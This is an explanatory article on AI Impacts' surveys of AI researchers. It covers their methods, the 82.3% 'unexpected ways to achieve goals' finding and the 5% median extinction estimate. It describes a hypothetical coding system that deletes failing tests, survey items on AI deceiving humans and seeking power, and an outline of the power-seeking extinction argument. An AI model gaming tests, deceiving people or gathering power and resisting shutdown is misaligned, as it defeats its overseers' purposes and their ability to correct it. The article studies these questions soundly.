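# What surveys of AI researchers say about how AI will pursue goals and whether it could cause human extinction

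## The surveys, their respondents and the terms they use

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask people who publish in the field when machines will match human workers, how the machines will go about their tasks, and whether the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

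Two findings of the 2023 survey have spread most widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". It also reported a median estimate of 5% for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reduced this to researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

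The 82.3% is the share of respondents who chose one of the top two labels on a verbal scale, not a probability that researchers gave. The 5% is the median (middle) probability that respondents gave. The question behind it also covered outcomes short of extinction and set no time limit. Of the 2,778 people who took part, about 650 answered the first question and 1,321 answered the second.

### The series since 2016

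Polls of this kind predate the ESPAI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described a field in which some people feared very capable machines within a few decades and others considered the idea science fiction, and they surveyed opinion to find out how it was distributed. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

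The ESPAI took up the same subject and counted as an expert anyone who had recently published in one of a fixed list of conferences and journals. Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method after running the survey four times, gives two reasons for asking these people. The first is that commentators had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. That would be reassuring if true, and a survey can test it. The second is that governments already act on guesses about the future of AI, usually without saying so, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than those of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the respondents' guesses are very accurate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 waves by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues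 (the journal version of the 2024 preprint), similarly cautions that its respondents know AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting.

The first wave went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), dealt mostly with dates, but the questionnaire already asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be for humanity, with "extremely bad" as one possible outcome. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second wave as a rerun with almost every question unchanged. The main addition was a pair of questions that explicitly mentioned extinction. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that the older question had come to look ambiguous, since "extremely bad" might cover a wide range of disasters.

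In 2023 the team widened the sample from two venues to six and wrote to about 20,000 people. It also added questions, including the eleven on the characteristics of AI systems in 2043. The 82.3% therefore has no counterpart in the 2016 or 2022 surveys, although the question on long-run effects has been asked since the first survey. AI Impacts tested the new questions on computer science graduate students and others, who explained aloud how they understood each one.

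| Wave | Field dates | Venues sampled | Respondents | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | May 2017 (preprint); 2018 (journal) |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | August 2022 (web report); October 2025 (journal) |
| 2023 | October 2023 (main survey 15 to 24 October) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | January 2024 (preprint); October 2025 (journal) |
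| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | September 2026 |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the most prestigious machine learning conferences. AAAI and IJCAI are slightly less prestigious conferences that cover AI more broadly, and JMLR is a journal. The list is mostly conferences because machine learning researchers publish most of their work there. Sources give slightly different dates for the 2023 wave. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 11 to 15 October for a pilot study, with the main survey directly after it, while the journal paper gives 5 October as the start of fieldwork.

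AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the number of respondents and the kind of venue. It also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, since the same web page lists 2,778 respondents for the year before. The survey date, the venues and most of the figures come from a press report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and the survey team dropped those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The answers show what researchers thought at the end of 2024 and were published 21 months later.

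### Two definitions of human-level AI

Several ESPAI questions depend on one of two hypothetical milestones. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted onto a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They are also told to assume that human science continues without major disruption.

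This is a demanding standard. A system that outperformed professionals at all desk work but could not wire a house would not meet it, nor would one that did everything well but cost ten times a human wage. But HLMI could exist before any employer used it.

The second milestone, full automation of labour (FAOL), is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, unaided "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. The exclusion for jury service and the instruction about feasibility apply here too, but the assumption about undisturbed science does not. Respondents who get this question start by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they choose as likely to be among the last to become fully automatable.

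The 2023 forecasts put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and on full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two forecasts are 69 years apart.

The definitions also matter for the extinction figures. In the question on long-run effects (the "value question" from here on), respondents must assume that HLMI will exist at some point, even if they doubt it, and say how good or bad the result will be. The direct extinction questions are about future AI advances in general and don't mention HLMI, so respondents may count harm from systems far below the HLMI standard.

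### Three ways of answering

Most ESPAI questions call for an answer in one of three forms: a choice on a verbal scale, a probability, or a date.

The questions about AI systems in 2043 use a verbal scale of likelihood, but the labels do not mean the same thing throughout the questionnaire. On a question about whether users in 2028 will be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices, "likely" means 60 to 90%. On another, about whether an argument for runaway technological progress is broadly correct, "likely" means 61 to 80%, and "quite likely" is the next band up. Someone who is 85% sure would therefore tick "likely" on the first question and "quite likely" on the second. Other verbal scales in the survey measure importance or concern and have no probabilities attached.

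Respondents answer the extinction questions with a percentage. They answer the value question with five percentages, which must add up to 100, for outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". These are subjective probabilities, meaning that they express how strongly a person believes something and are not calculated from past cases. Someone who answers 5% claims to be about as confident as she would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of twenty. A single event cannot show such a figure to be right or wrong. Testing it would require many forecasts of 5%, to see whether about one in twenty came true, and nobody will ever have that record for human extinction.

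Questions about timing combine probabilities with dates. In 2023 half the respondents to the HLMI question said in how many years they would give it a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half gave their probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way each person supplies three points on a curve that rises over time. The survey team fits a gamma distribution to the three points (a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, so it will usually pass near the points and not exactly through them) and then averages the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI exists within *t* years, the combined forecast from *n* respondents is

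*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

and the date that newspapers print is the one at which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. For HLMI in 2023 that was 2047. The procedure can yield a date that few respondents would recognise as their own. Take one person who is 90% sure of HLMI by 2047 and another who gives it 10%: their average is even odds, which neither of them believes.

### Why so few people answer each question

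The survey takes about 15 minutes and has far more questions than anyone could answer in that time, so at each stage AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of several questions, or to one of several wordings of the same question. In 2023, every respondent got the value question, but most other questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. For example, each person estimated dates for four of 39 specific tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. The team assigned more respondents to some questions than others, based on how important the question was and how much it would gain from a larger sample.

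The direct extinction question had three wordings, and each respondent saw one. The general extinction question is about future AI advances causing extinction, without specifying how. The loss-of-control question is only about extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The 100-year question is the general question with a 100-year time limit.

| Item in the 2023 survey | Form of answer | Number answering |
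|---|---|---|
| Value question | Five probabilities | 2,704 |
| Arrival of HLMI | Date and probability | 1,714 |
| Arrival of FAOL | Date and probability | 774 |
| General extinction question | Probability | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control question | Probability | 661 |
| 100-year question | Probability | 655 |
| Each of the eleven questions on AI systems in 2043 | Verbal scale | 649 to 667 |

One wording of the extinction question drew only 655 answers because about three quarters of the 2,778 respondents never saw it. The three wordings together drew 2,637 answers, or 95% of everyone who took part. AI Impacts calculates that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that 90% answered even the one skipped most often.

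Because respondents were assigned questions at random, each smaller group resembles the full set of respondents, apart from sampling error. The 82.3% figure comes from about 650 answers, which gives a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The full sample would have reduced that to about one and a half. The 2022 extinction figures are less precise, since only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the one on loss of control. Random assignment can't correct for the fact that most of the invited researchers never replied.

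The design also limits how well we can link the two famous findings. If respondents were assigned to the two sets of questions independently, only about 300 people in 2023 would have answered both the questions on AI systems in 2043 and the general extinction question. The published percentages alone don't show whether the people who expect AI to pursue goals in unexpected ways are the same people who fear extinction.

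### Median and mean

The median and the mean each summarize many answers in one number, and on the extinction questions they are far apart. The median is the middle answer when all are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same figures as for the 1,321 respondents to the general extinction question in 2023. A minority with high estimates raises the mean without changing the median. If the fifth researcher answered 100% instead of 65%, the mean would rise to 23.2% and the median would still be 5%.

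The median has its own weakness when people favour round numbers, because it tends to stay the same and then jump. Grace noticed in 2022 that the middle of the answers lay close to the border between those who said 5% and those who said 10%, so a small difference between two groups could move the median from one figure to the other. In the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, the median on the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about two points, to 18.3%.

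## What researchers were asked about how future AI will pursue goals

The 82.3% figure comes from the "trait questions", eleven items that AI Impacts put to about 650 respondents in 2023. Each item described a trait, and respondents said how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have it in 2043. Grace and colleagues picked traits that often come up in arguments about the risks of AI. These cover what systems can do, how predictable and trustworthy they are, how far they direct themselves, and whether users can "jailbreak" them (talk them out of the limits their developers set). The table gives six of the eleven.

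| Trait | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Find unexpected ways to achieve goals" | 82.3% likely or very likely |
| "Be able to talk like a human expert on most topics" | 81.4% likely or very likely |
| "Frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans" | 69.1% likely or very likely |
| "Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal without this being intended by humans" | Median at "even chance" or higher |
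| "Can be trusted to accurately explain their actions" | Median "even chance" |
| "Take actions to attain power" | Median below "even chance" |

Power-seeking was the only one of the eleven with a median below "even chance". Grace and colleagues kept that result in the text of the peer-reviewed version but dropped the three percentages.

The labels ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and "even chance" meant 40 to 60%. A separate question about the year 2028 used the same range for "even chance" and defined "very unlikely" as below 10%, "unlikely" as 10 to 40%, "likely" as 60 to 90% and "very likely" as above 90%. If the trait questions also used those ranges, as they probably did, 82.3% of respondents put the chance of unexpected methods above 60%. Between 2 and 18 people per trait answered "I don't understand", and the survey team excluded those answers.

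Few of these answers amount to a consensus. No more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" for any trait, and no more than 55% chose "very unlikely". For unexpected methods, at least 27% must therefore have chosen "likely" rather than "very likely". Given the probability bands above, the average probability across all respondents for that trait could be anywhere from about 50% to about 90%.

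### What "at least some" allows

The trait questions were about "at least some" leading systems, which makes it easy to agree. Suppose a respondent expects twenty leading systems in 2043 and gives each a 10% chance of having a certain trait. If the twenty chances are independent, the probability that at least one system has it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

and the respondent should tick "likely", almost "very likely", for a trait that she expects any given system to lack. The chances would not really be independent, since companies train their systems in similar ways, and the more the systems resemble each other the closer the figure falls to 10%. Even so, nobody can read the 82.3% as a forecast about the typical system.

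The items also differ in how often a system must show the behaviour described. A system that found an unexpected way to achieve a goal once in a million tasks would have the first trait. The item on surprising behaviour includes the word "frequently", and the share of respondents who called it likely was 13 percentage points lower. That word may explain part of the gap, although the two items also differ in other ways.

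The median respondent gave only about even odds that, twenty years later, any leading AI system could be relied on to explain its own actions accurately. Because this trait is desirable and the question again required only one system to have it, the result is arguably more discouraging than the 82.3% figure.

### Two kinds of unexpected method

A chess program sacrifices its queen for no reason a human expert can see, then delivers checkmate twenty moves later. Nobody minds that the method was unforeseen, because the program won, as its owner wanted. As long as the program can make only legal moves, it can't win in a way that defeats the owner's purpose.

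Suppose a company tells a coding system to get a payments program through 200 automated tests. The program passes 197 but fails the other three because it sometimes charges customers twice. The coding system deletes those three tests. All the remaining tests pass, as the company asked, but the program still sometimes charges customers twice. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which means that a system meets the stated target in a way that defeats the reason for setting it. It was possible because the tests only stood in for the working program the company wanted.

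Both systems found an unexpected way to achieve a goal, so respondents could tick "very likely" whether they were admiring the chess program or alarmed by the deleted tests. The item also doesn't specify whether the goals are ones that people set or ones that a system picked up in training without anyone choosing them.

Other answers in the same survey make it hard to treat agreement as fear. Nearly as many people expected systems that talk like human experts, which is simply a skill. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts chose at random who got the trait questions, so the share should be about the same in that group. Since 82.3% of the group expected unexpected methods, at least about half (82.3% + 68.3% − 100% = 50.6%) should have expected both unexpected methods and good outcomes on balance,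 though many of these optimists still gave some probability to disaster. Of the 671 respondents who said how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

Some critics thought the respondents were too relaxed. One, in the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, could not see how unintended deception could fail to occur by 2043, and complained that the answers to the trait questions were inconsistent with each other. If one trait implies another, no respondent should rate the first as more likely than the second. For example, a system that deceives people when nobody intended it to has presumably found an unexpected way to achieve its goal, so deception should never be rated more likely than unexpected methods. But other apparent contradictions are not real, because the questions are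 about "at least some" systems. A respondent can consistently think it likely that one leading system will deceive its users and that a rival's system will explain itself accurately.

### Whether users in 2028 will know a system's reasons

Unexpected methods are less dangerous if people can find out why a system chose them. AI Impacts therefore asked 912 respondents whether, for typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028, it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". AI Impacts defined "true reasons" to mean that the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", whether or not the decision was right.

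| Answer | Share of 912 respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10 to 40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40 to 60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60 to 90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

These figures are from the journal article and add up to 101% because of rounding. The AI Impacts results page lists 5% in the top row, evidently an error, since the column would then add up to only 80%.

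Among respondents, 61% thought it less than 40% likely that users would know a system's true reasons, and 20% thought it more than 50% likely. The definition requires an explanation to be both correct and understandable to people. Respondents could therefore answer "unlikely" because they doubted that a system would report its reasoning accurately, or because they thought the reasoning would be too complicated to put into words. Only the first doubt relates to deception. The definition also seems to leave out cases in which engineers work out a system's reasons by examining its internals rather than relying on its reports.

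Grace and colleagues compare this result with the trait question on trustworthy explanations, where the median answer was "even chance" rather than "unlikely". The 2028 question was about typical systems, while the 2043 question was about at least some systems. A respondent who expected no progress between 2028 and 2043 could therefore still give the higher answer for 2043, because one unusually transparent system would be enough.

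### Russell's alignment problem

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked another set of questions about the difference between the chess program and the deleted tests. Respondents first read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell says the main worry about highly advanced AI is its ability to make good decisions, not that it might become conscious. A "good" decision here means one that scores well on the system's utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. He sees two difficulties. The first is that the formula may not match human values, which are hard to define. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it carry out its task.

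Russell then describes a system that chooses the values of *n* variables but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of them. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

For example, suppose a hospital has 100 hours of nurses' time a day to divide between treating patients (*x* hours) and preventing infections (*y* hours). The benefit to patients is *x* × *y*, so treatment does no good without infection prevention. An even split gives the best possible result, 50 × 50 = 2,500. The managers ask a scheduling system to maximise treatment hours and forget to mention infection prevention, so the objective depends on only one of the two variables (*n* is 2 and *k* is 1). The system sets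 *x* to 100 and *y* to 0, because any hour spent preventing infections would reduce treatment hours, and the benefit falls to zero.

A weaker system with the same faulty instruction might be able to move only ten hours away from the even split. It will choose 60 and 40, for a benefit of 2,400, and the hospital loses 4%. The harm a bad objective does depends on how much the system can change, which is why Russell's argument is about highly capable systems.

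AI Impacts asked three questions about the argument. The first was whether it points at an important problem. Of 1,322 respondents, 13% said the problem was "among the most important problems in the field", 41% called it very important, 32% moderately important, and 9% not important. The other 5% said it was not a real problem.

Of 1,274 respondents, 57% thought the problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 13% thought it was easier or much easier.

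Respondents were almost evenly split on whether working on the problem today is more or less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Of 1,321 respondents, 31% said it was more or much more valuable, 39% said it was as valuable, and 30% said it was less or much less valuable. AI Impacts did not ask for reasons, but several would fit the wording of the question. A respondent may think that the problem matters a great deal but will only become pressing with later systems, as the hospital example suggests, or that it is so hard that work done now would achieve little. She may also think other problems in AI are very important too. Grace and colleagues report that, since 2016, respondents have come to see the problem as more important, more urgent and harder.

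Support was much stronger for AI safety research in general. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise it compared with the present, 70% of 1,329 respondents said more or much more, up from 49% in 2016. This is consistent with the lukewarm answers on Russell's problem, because someone can want more safety research without thinking that the alignment problem deserves more effort than anything else in the field. The survey's definition of safety research included any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as policy research and methods for checking software mathematically. Respondents were also asked to compare the priority of safety research with its current level, not with the priority of other AI research.

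### Which scenarios worry researchers

AI Impacts also gave 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. The highest share, 86%, chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes. The share was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

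Two of the eleven scenarios were about goals. In one, "a powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power, and people have less say in decisions. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how much extreme concern each drew, and these two came seventh and tenth. But in its short summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts reports that at least a third of participants thought each of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern.

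Deepfakes were at the top of the ranking and the wrong-goals scenarios were well below, which the LessWrong critic thought was upside down. But the ranking doesn't show that respondents thought deepfakes were the worse outcome. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may cause concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't show which. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so a respondent could be certain of that harm and still think a catastrophe from badly set goals would be far worse but improbable. The thirty-year limit also lowers the ranking of anything respondents expect to happen later.

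The low rank of the wrong-goals scenarios fits the researchers' answer on power-seeking. Most expected AI systems to pursue goals in surprising ways, but far fewer seem to have thought this would lead systems to take control from people.

### From pursuing a goal to catastrophe

Grace and colleagues found the power-seeking result notable because power-seeking is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. They cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In outline, the argument starts with AI systems that can plan and act better than people, but whose goals differ somewhat from what people want, because people describe their wishes badly or because training rewards behaviour that merely looks good. The systems then pursue those goals in ways nobody foresaw. Having more money, computing power and access helps with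 very many goals, as does not being switched off, so some systems try to secure these things. If people notice too late or not at all, the systems may gain enough power to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control.

| Step in the argument | Closest item in the survey | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems can outperform people | Arrival of HLMI | 50% chance by 2047 |
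| Their goals differ from what people want | Russell's problem | 54% rated it very important or higher |
| They pursue goals in unforeseen ways | "Find unexpected ways to achieve goals" | 82.3% likely or very likely |
| They gather power as a means to their goals | "Take actions to attain power" | Median below "even chance" |
| People do not notice in time | Unintended deception; trustworthy explanations | Medians at "even chance" or higher, and at "even chance" |
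| Humanity dies out or loses control for good | Loss-of-control question | Median 10% |

The survey items match the steps only loosely. On the second step, respondents judged how important Russell's problem is but did not estimate how likely future systems are to have the wrong goals. No item covers the last part of the fifth step, whether people who did notice could still stop a system.

Respondents were most doubtful about the fourth step. At least half thought it less than 40% likely that any leading system in 2043 would take actions to attain power. That estimate is surprisingly low, because a single system would be enough and, if the question is read broadly, a program that asks for wider access to a company's files to finish a job has already taken such an action. Someone might accept the third step but reject the fourth because most tasks are short and limited, so a clever shortcut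 saves effort but extra power wouldn't help. A defender of the argument would reply that companies want systems for long, open-ended projects, where extra resources do help.

The trait questions were about AI in 2043, but respondents as a group gave HLMI even odds by 2047, four years later. A researcher could think power-seeking unlikely in 2043 and likely later, once systems are more capable. The general extinction question and the loss-of-control question have no time limit, so the same researcher could, without contradiction, rate the trait unlikely and give a high probability of extinction.

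Readers also can't multiply the answers in the table to get a probability of catastrophe, because AI Impacts didn't ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a respondent thinks unforeseen methods are 80% likely and power-seeking is 30% likely. The probability that both occur could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how closely she thinks they are connected. According to the argument, they are closely connected, because a system that is good at finding routes to its goal will sooner or later find the ones that involve gaining power. If she accepted this, she would put the probability of both near 30%, but her two separate answers wouldn't show that.

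The connection could at least be tested across people, by checking whether those who expect unforeseen methods or power-seeking also give higher probabilities of extinction. Neither the preprint nor the journal article includes that comparison, but AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online, and they should allow it. About half of those who rated the traits should also have received the general extinction question, and the rest one of the other two wordings. AI Impacts' account of the method says that everyone who completed the survey was asked about extinction-like outcomes in two separate questions, so nearly all of the roughly 650 people who rated the traits should have given at least one such probability. With that many people, a correlation as weak as 0.08 would be distinguishable from chance.

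## What researchers were asked about extinction, and what they answered

AI Impacts asked the value question early in the 2023 questionnaire and one of three versions of the direct extinction question (general, loss-of-control or 100-year) at the end.

### The wording

In the value question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes for the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity "in the long run". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction-market page where people bet on the next survey's result, lists the outcomes as "extremely good" (with the example "rapid growth in human flourishing"), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (with the example "human extinction"). The figures that people quote from this question are the probabilities respondents gave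 to "extremely bad".

The direct versions of the question all began "What probability do you put on" and covered the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the time limit.

| Version | Cause of the harm | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| General extinction question | "future AI advances" | None |
| Loss-of-control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None |
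| 100-year question | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" |

Any catastrophe that fits one of the two narrower versions of the question also fits the general one, so a consistent person would never give a narrower version a higher probability. Each respondent saw only one version, but the group asked about loss of control gave higher answers than the group asked the general question, which suggests that wording affects these estimates.

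### The answers

| Question | Year | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value question ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Value question ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| General extinction question | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General extinction question | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| General extinction question | 2024 | Some of the 1,489 below | 10% | 18.3% |
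| Loss-of-control question | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Loss-of-control question | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year question | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| All three direct versions together | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, except the median for the three versions combined, which comes from a Czech press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Grace noted in 2022 that the median on the value question had also been 5% in 2016.

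Between 2022 and 2023, the mean on the value question fell by five points, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean on the general extinction question rose by half a point, so the results don't consistently suggest that researchers became less worried. The extinction question had only 149 answers in 2022, so a real fall of up to about three points could have gone undetected, but a fall of five probably could not.

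Of those who got a direct question in 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The preprint gives this threshold as "greater than 10%" in its text but "10% or higher" in its chart. The chart must be right, because if 51.4% had answered above 10%, the median for that version would also have been above 10%, and no version had a median that high.

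### Ten answers with a median of 5%

The 2023 answers to the general extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These ten invented answers have the same median and mean: 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70%. Without the two highest, the mean would fall to 5.9%.

The median answer in this group is 5%, which means that at least half the members answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more. The researchers do not agree on that figure, since only three of the ten gave it, one considers the catastrophe impossible, and another thinks it more likely than not.

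The real answers were just as scattered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. So at least about one respondent in twenty answered 0%, and about one in twenty answered 70% or more. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, was 23 percentage points. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, the same as in the invented group, where it runs from 1% to 20%.

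Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and their answers were close together, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys of experts, so their answers are not independent evidence about the risk. Users may also take the models' agreement as a sign of consensus, although the researchers themselves disagree.

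News reports have confused the median with the mean. IFLScience wrote that the "mean prediction" was 5%, when the mean was over three times that. Which one to use depends on the purpose. The median better describes the ordinary respondent. The mean is the estimate you would get, on average, by adopting the view of a respondent picked at random, so it allows for the possibility that the pessimists are right.

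Three of the ten people said 5%. If two of them had said 10% instead, the median would have doubled to 10%, but the mean would have risen by only one point, to 17.2%. A small shift in answers also seems to explain the change in the median between 2023 and 2024. Portfolio reports that 51% of those asked a direct version of the question in 2024 answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. The published figures for 2023 imply that between 44% and 48% answered 10% or more. A shift of three to seven people in every hundred was therefore enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

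The mean across the three versions rose from about 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2% in 2024. The increase is roughly twice the typical sampling error, so it probably isn't due to chance alone. Researchers seem to have become more worried between the two surveys, but by much less than a doubling of the median would suggest.

### Hope and fear in the same answers

The value question has five outcomes, so it shows what else a person expects besides the worst case. For example, a respondent might put 30% on extremely good, 35% on good, 15% on neutral, 13% on bad and 7% on extremely bad. Grace and colleagues would count her as a net optimist because she gives good outcomes 65% in total and bad ones 20%, even though she also gives a 7% chance to something like human extinction.

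In 2023, 68.3% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they expected HLMI to turn out well on balance, and 48.4% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Optimists who gave it at least 5% therefore made up about 33% of all respondents. Since 57.8% of all respondents gave it at least 5%, more than half of that group were optimists, and it would be a mistake to read the 57.8% as the share of pessimists.

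Of the net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts concluded that the survey had found few confident optimists or pessimists. Grace and colleagues argue that experts wouldn't be this divided if they all understood strong evidence that a catastrophe was either certain or implausible.

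Someone can consistently assign a large probability to both extremes. They may think that machines able to do every job would transform the world, and be unsure only whether the change would be good or bad. They would then consider a neutral result unlikely, because it would require HLMI to make little difference in the long run, or its good and bad effects to roughly cancel out.

### Extinction and disempowerment

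The headlines about AI wiping out humanity left out disempowerment, which the general extinction question also covers and which people can survive. For example, AI systems could irreversibly take over every important decision while people live in comfort and no one dies. A respondent who thinks this likely should give a high answer to the general extinction question.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace explains that the team chose the broader wording because it was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive. She lists the resulting vagueness among the survey's most serious limitations. She suspects that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the estimates, because some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in open-ended comments and because, in her experience, AI researchers often express more concern about things other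 than extinction. Neither reason shows how large that part is, so a respondent who answers 5% may mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

The ambiguity affects which causes a reader should worry about. Grace points out that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. An engineered virus is a more obvious way to kill everyone than to leave everyone alive without power. Respondents would also have to decide whether the human species has lost power if a small group uses AI to maintain a permanent dictatorship. Some would count that case under the general extinction question and others wouldn't. It fits the loss-of-control question badly, because the AI in a dictatorship like this does exactly what its owners want.

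"Extremely bad" on the value question is vaguer still, because extinction is only an example. A war that killed a billion people could count even if societies later recovered, whereas recovery would rule it out on the direct questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind, since the answers to the value question were close to the answers to the direct ones. This is weak evidence, because a broader category should get at least as much probability as a narrower one, yet the mean was 9% on the value question and 16.2% on the general extinction question. The form of the questions evidently drove the answers apart, so we can't infer from a similar median what respondents had in mind.

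The median answer to the 100-year question was also 5%. AI Impacts infers that the median researcher puts the risk over all time at 5% or more, since a risk can't shrink when the period gets longer. A steady risk that added up to 5% over a century would be about one in 2,000 each year. Few respondents can have had a steady risk in mind, because AI capabilities are changing.

### Assuming that HLMI will exist

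Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected partly because respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He said that almost any result from such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

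The assumption matters to anyone who wants to use the value question as an estimate of overall risk. Its answers are conditional probabilities, meaning that they say how likely a bad outcome is if HLMI exists. Take a respondent who thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and who puts the risk of extinction at 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%

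but on the value question she should answer 10%. A sceptic who thought HLMI almost impossible could also answer 10% while believing that the real danger was tiny.

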